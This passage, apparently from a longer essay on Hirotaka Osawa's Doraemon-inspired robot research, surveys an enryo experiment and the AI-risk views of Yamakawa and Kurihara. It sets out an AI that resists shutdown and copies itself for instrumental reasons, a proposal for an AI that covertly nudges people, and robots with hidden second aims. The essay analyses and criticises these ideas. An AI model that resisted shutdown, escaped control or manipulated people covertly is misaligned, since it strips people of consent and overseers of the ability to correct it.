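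An experiment at Toyama Prefectural University, outside Osawa's group, comes closer to testing the first of his three steps. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would see *enryo*, the Japanese habit of holding back out of consideration for others, in a machine. Twenty students played a computer game in pairs, each pair teamed with an agent. Each player moved a basket to catch falling apples. The team gained 100 points for every apple it caught and lost 100 whenever an apple hit the ground or two baskets collided.

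Each pair played with two versions of the agent. One, meant to make people take the design stance, always headed straight for the apple, even if this meant hitting a player who had got there first. The other, meant to invite the intentional stance, stopped and rocked back and forth, as if hesitating, when both human players were closer to the apple than it was. In a second experiment, people online watched recordings of the games, and each person saw only one version of the agent.

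People did see *enryo* in the hesitating agent, and they found it more human-like and more likeable than the other agent. Those who saw it as considerate also tended to take more initiative themselves. The agent was only a basket, so a face or voice can't explain these results. People may have liked it partly because it caused fewer collisions, which cost the team points, rather than because it seemed considerate.

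The result supports Osawa's view that behaviour alone can make people read intentions into a machine. It also illustrates the objection to his definition, because people saw consideration in an agent that compared a few distances and followed a fixed rule, with no representation of what the other players wanted.

### Prototypes and the artience project

By 2023 Osawa had a finished prototype robot, and his laboratory was developing more. He told AD STUDIES that he wanted to focus more on combining the work of his interaction team, which dealt with the first step, with that of his intelligence team, which dealt with the second. The third step was still an idea.

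Osawa has since brought in large language models. A robot that says only "do" and "ra" depends on people to complete its meaning, as the trash can depends on them to pick up litter, but a robot with a language model can say exactly what it means. Okada finds the complete, correct answers of smart speakers rather distant, because they seem to leave the listener nothing to contribute. One of his robots tells folk tales and forgets important words, and children eagerly supply them. If Okada is right, fluent speech could make Osawa's robot more capable but harder to feel close to, unless its designers leave gaps in what it says. Osawa will have to deal with this to achieve his stated aim of connecting with people through both *kokoro* and words.

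In 2024, Osawa's laboratory and the chemicals group artience, formerly called Toyo Ink, announced joint research on bringing such agents into everyday life. artience makes sensors from its own chemical materials and analyses the data they collect, and the laboratory contributes its research on how people and agents interact. Sensors could help with the second of Osawa's three steps, since a robot has to detect people's behaviour before it can use it to read their minds. However, the announcement doesn't describe a design of that kind or give a product or a date.

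Osawa's comment on the project focused on his wish to make human-agent interaction an industry. He thinks this will take companies and other like-minded partners as well as university laboratories. He also hopes that technology developed on the way to Doraemon will spread around the world, so people could benefit from the work long before they accept a robot as Doraemon.

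## What does he say about living with advanced AI and its risks?

Osawa's comments on the future of AI are mostly about whether ordinary people will be comfortable with it. In his 2023, 2025 and 2026 interviews, he discusses access to technology, the pace of change and the happiness of the people who help him. He takes no position in them on loss of control, superintelligence, misuse, regulation or mass unemployment. The interviewers didn't ask him about these dangers, so his silence doesn't show that he thinks they are small. Two researchers close to his early work, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Satoshi Kurihara, have discussed them at length. Osawa also gives no date for AGI in the interviews, and his 2044 deadline applies only to his own project.

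### Access, acceptance and free time

In 2023 Osawa told AD STUDIES that the social impact of his group's research rests on one premise, creating an age in which science and technology benefit everyone. He therefore wants machines that make reluctant people want to learn, as the grandchild with the smartphone does.

He describes a problem of exclusion, in which people who can't face learning a new system get nothing from it, however capable it is. Yamakawa described a harsher kind in 2017, when he predicted that people who knew how to use AI would become dramatically more productive while everyone else's work lost value, and that the resulting discontent could lead to war. He suggested a basic income, which in Japan might be 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month. A friendlier machine would help people who find AI hard to use, but it would do little for someone whose job has lost its value because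 AI can do it.

In 2025 tourism.jp asked Osawa about the next five years. He laughed and said his research group has a saying that predicting the future is unnecessary and meaningless, because technology moves too fast even for specialists. When people ask whether he foresaw ChatGPT, he replies that he had predicted the unpredictable, so it was both expected and unexpected. He is more interested in whether people will accept new technology. For example, people might not be surprised by travel by remote-controlled robot, but they may still not be ready for it.

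Osawa advises keeping some time free. He thinks people who accept new technologies will survive into the next era, and that those who are always busy with work have no room for anything new. (The English text quotes him as saying that busy people are "able to accept" new technologies, but his argument only makes sense with "unable".) If technology cut eight hours' work to seven, he would spend the extra hour on travel. He suggests planning a weekend trip for the end of every month, a year in advance, and using it to think over the past month and collect new things to try at work. The interview was for a travel column, which may explain why he focuses on travel.

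This is reasonable advice for people who control their own hours. But an employer may fill the saved hour with more work or stop paying for it. The advice also depends on two forecasts, that technology will keep changing quickly and that people who adapt will do better. Osawa therefore rejects only predictions of particular inventions and dates.

Yamakawa's forecasts give Osawa some support on this point. In a survey around 2011–12, Yamakawa estimated that human-level AI would arrive in 2023. By 2017 he leaned towards about 2030, WBAI's official target. But people can prepare for advanced AI without knowing when it will arrive. Free time helps people adjust after a technology has arrived, which is enough if they can correct their early mistakes, but Yamakawa worries about mistakes that would leave nobody alive to correct them.

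In the early 2026 Keio University interview, Osawa hoped that people would find happiness in building Doraemon together. This would give them something to do besides wait for new technology. But his hope concerns people who choose to join his project, and we learn little from it about how he thinks everyone else should live with AI that other organisations build.

### Yamakawa on control and extinction

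Yamakawa was already talking publicly about machines beyond human control in August 2015, when Osawa was in the first year of his master's course. In Dentsu-ho's *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, he said that if whole brain architecture succeeded, the first human-level AI should resemble a human brain. But AI might then begin designing successively better AI faster than people could control, and the resemblance to the brain might not last. He wanted researchers to work out how to control AI before it surpassed people, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the need to design an AI's values and contain it properly.

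Yamakawa used an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to explain how a harmless goal could become dangerous. Suppose someone gives an AI the single goal of winning at chess. It can't accumulate knowledge while it is switched off, so it may develop a further goal of staying on, and copy itself to other computers over the internet. It may also try to get more computing power. These intermediate goals could make it hostile to people without anyone intending it. Yamakawa didn't think it realistic to assume that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but he thought the possible damage was too great to ignore.

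In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he gave a broader account of the danger, naming as the greatest risk an increase in the number of decision-makers able to wipe out humanity. He compared people with bamboo spears in a large field, who are very unlikely to kill everyone, to people with bombs in a small room, where any one of them could. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but nobody can imagine trusting ten billion. He said AI makes this worse by speeding up weapons development, and that advanced AIs could become decision-makers themselves.

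Yamakawa suggested that one could calculate a "half-life" for humanity from the number of such decision-makers. In the simplest version, each of N decision-makers has the same small, independent chance p of destroying humanity in a given year. The yearly risk is then about N × p, and humanity's chance of surviving falls to 50% after about 0.69/(N × p) years. If p were one in a billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the half-life would be about 6,900 years with 100,000 decision-makers. With 10 million, the number Yamakawa mentioned, the yearly risk would be a hundred times higher and the half-life only about 69 years, even though each person would be no more dangerous. He added that the calculation becomes complicated once it includes people who would try to stop the others, and he wasn't sure how valuable it would be.

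Yamakawa also expected little time to react. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that AI would need 16 years to go from matching one person to matching all of humanity. Yamakawa thought it might take days or months, because human-level AI could do AI research itself, in great numbers and around the clock, unless something like a shortage of electricity held it back. He therefore wanted safety work to move quickly, and he warned against "normalcy bias", the habit of assuming that things will be fine because they have been so far. He had suggested measures including a network kill switch for AI running in the cloud.

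Yamakawa's views are closest to Osawa's when he discusses machines that resemble people. He expected a brain-like AI to be easier to give human values, and easier to communicate with even if it became more intelligent than people. An AI that looked after children, for example, would need to understand their feelings. He considered this equivalent to value alignment, the effort to make an AI's aims match human values. He mentioned Doraemon as one of the robots that live alongside people in Japanese stories. But by his own 2015 argument, the protection offered by a brain-like design could disappear once AI began to redesign itself.

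Yamakawa and Osawa also differ over the place of humans in the future. Yamakawa said, as a "very personal view", that intelligence itself seemed worth preserving, perhaps in artificial or genetically modified beings rather than in humans. Osawa's project depends on people, since only they can recognise a robot as Doraemon.

### Kurihara on trust and dependence

Satoshi Kurihara worked with Osawa on the 2017 accumulator model and sat on his thesis panel. Kurihara's *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (roughly, "What the AI threat really is, and how people and AI can live together"), from around 2021, separates several fears that people tend to confuse. On jobs, he argued that it is people who take work from other people, using AI as a tool. Bias comes from the people who produce, collect and label the data, and training concentrates it. Control is already a problem with ordinary software, since no engineer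 understands every line of an operating system. He thought the realistic answer was for AI to monitor AI, though he regretted that this leaves people less and less room to intervene. He treated autonomous weapons as a separate danger.

Another fear arises when machines seem conscious. Kurihara classed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog AIBO as tools, but most people see them as conscious machines that act on their own initiative, and then start to imagine that such machines might hurt them. This complicates Osawa's plan, which relies on people sensing a mind in a robot and warming to it, because sensing a mind can also frighten them.

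Kurihara nevertheless wants AI to become more autonomous. Kurihara's later essay *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social change through the coexistence of people and AI"), from about 2024, compares today's general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife, whose owner has to choose the right blade. An autonomous AI would understand the situation and choose for itself. People would give it a broad aim, such as keeping the house clean, and it would work out the smaller steps. Eventually it could show *omotenashi*, the Japanese ideal of hospitality in which a host meets guests' needs before they ask.

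People would have to trust an autonomous AI not to exploit them, which is different from trusting a tool to be accurate. Kurihara gives the example of a child who asks for juice on a hot day. There is no danger of heatstroke, and the parent refuses because too many sweet drinks are bad for the child. People would stop using a tool that refused them, but they might accept a refusal from an AI they believed was acting for their good.

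He expects this trust to grow as people follow an AI's judgement on easy problems and see good results. In time they might let it decide harder questions, such as climate change and war, which he doubts humanity can solve unaided. His model is the Buddha in *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King believes he has flown to the end of the world, but then finds he is still in the Buddha's hand. Kurihara thinks the Buddha's mistake was to reveal himself. An AI could watch over people in the same way and nudge them without their noticing, so that they believed they had solved their problems alone.

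This undermines his own case for trust. He argues that following an AI's judgement is different from being under its control, because people choose to follow it. But people can't agree to or correct a nudge they don't notice. A hidden guardian would be especially dangerous if its aims changed, and Kurihara warns in the same essay that people could lose control completely if an AI rewrote its own aims.

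He had seen a smaller version of the problem when he helped to make a new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka with AI. He came away worried that a biased AI partner might gradually change how a person creates without the person realising it. By April 2026 he was worried about thinking in general, and in *AI Ethics*, a note introducing a book of that name which he edited, Kurihara (2026) warned that relying too much on AI makes people less able to think for themselves. He said that concern about young people's dependence had been growing since the previous year, and that people in Japan were barely discussing how education might curb it. The note gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how common dependence is. He also pointed out that armies had used autonomous weapons since the invasion of Ukraine, despite earlier moves at the United Nations to ban them.

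An AI that anticipated every need would probably encourage the dependence he fears. Kurihara partly anticipates this objection in his essay. He doesn't want life to become effortless, because people need hardship and obstacles to keep moving forward. A good AI would therefore have to withhold help at the right times, like the parent who refuses to buy the juice.

Osawa worries that people will keep useful machines at a distance, while Kurihara now worries that people will rely on them too much. Yamakawa's greatest fear would remain even if people relied on machines to the right degree, because it depends on how many people and machines can do irreparable harm.

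### Would a lovable robot be a safer one?

Osawa's approach could work as a safeguard in some cases, though he doesn't present it as one in these interviews. If a robot's behaviour makes its aims clear, the people around it can notice a mistake early. A kitchen robot that turned towards a hot pan and paused before reaching for it would give someone time to stop it. People who regularly help a robot would also learn how it normally behaves, and might quickly notice if something was wrong.

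In *Anthropomorphic Character as a Milestone of Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Osawa, Kawasaki and colleagues (2017) proposed the Mini-Dora as a milestone for AGI research partly because it requires human assistance. A robot that needs help can't do much harm alone. The Mini-Dora also addresses part of Kurihara's worry about dependence, because its owner has to keep thinking to guess what it means. Both advantages shrink as the robot becomes more capable, and Osawa now wants to give his robots language.

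The main difficulty is that people judge a robot's aims from what they can see, which its makers can design. In *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society*, Keio's Hirotaka Osawa (2025) notes that people who watch autonomous systems come to expect social interaction from them, sometimes unconsciously. These expectations needn't be accurate. For example, a companion robot might greet its owner warmly and remember her birthday, but have been trained to keep her talking because the manufacturer charges by the minute. If she concludes that the robot enjoys her company, she will predict very well that it keeps starting conversations, but she will have misunderstood the aim that matters most.

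The intentional stance, which Osawa uses to explain how people sense a mind, can't keep her from making this mistake, because a false account of a robot's aims can still give good predictions. Social recognition can't either, because everyone who meets the robot might agree that it is a friend.

A long record of good behaviour would not settle the matter either. Kurihara wants trust to grow from success with easy problems, but a robot with a second aim could solve those just as well, and the two aims might conflict only when much more was at stake. Osawa's example of the grandchild and the smartphone has a similar weakness. The grandparent has good reason to trust the grandchild after knowing her for years, but a machine that won the same trust by being likeable would not have earned it in the same way.

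People may also become attached to a machine that doesn't care about them. Hidenori Kawamura, an AI researcher at Hokkaido University, told high-school students in a careers magazine in October 2024 that people could easily feel loved by an AI, or fall in love with one, even though it was only programmed to act that way. He added that some might prefer an AI to a human partner, and that humanity might quietly die out if most people did. This is speculation, but long before then, an owner who loved her robot might ignore a warning about it or refuse to let anyone switch it off.

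Osawa's approach therefore combines two qualities that could have opposite effects on safety. People can correct a robot more easily if it is easy to understand, but they may be less willing to correct it if they love it. A machine can be easy to understand without being lovable, like a lift with a display that shows where it is going. Osawa wants both, so he would have to check that people's affection for his robots didn't weaken their judgement.

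The experiments with shiritori and falling apples can't show whether it would, since the agents in them had no hidden aims. Researchers could test this better by giving people a companion robot for several weeks, with a mild second aim such as recommending a particular brand. Some people would get a warm, expressive version and others a plain one. Researchers could compare how many people in each group noticed the second aim, how much they relied on the robot, and whether they would switch it off when advised to. People with the warm version might notice the second aim more often, if they paid closer attention to a robot they cared about.

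Some dangers appear only when many AI systems interact. Kurihara's example is the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Suppose that nearly all trading programs sell when prices fall quickly, and a few also sell when words like "disaster" fill social media. A burst of alarming posts triggers those few, prices drop, and the rest sell almost at once. Every program has worked as its designer intended, and nobody could have predicted the crash by studying just one of them. Kurihara imagines a future in which everyone carries a personal AI that cooperates with other people's, and Osawa's laboratory also hopes for an agent close to each person. Even owners who understood their own agents perfectly might not foresee what millions of them would do together.

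A close relationship also would not stop an owner who wants to cause harm, and a devoted robot might help him. Yamakawa's kill switch would be more useful in that case, as long as someone other than the owner controlled it.
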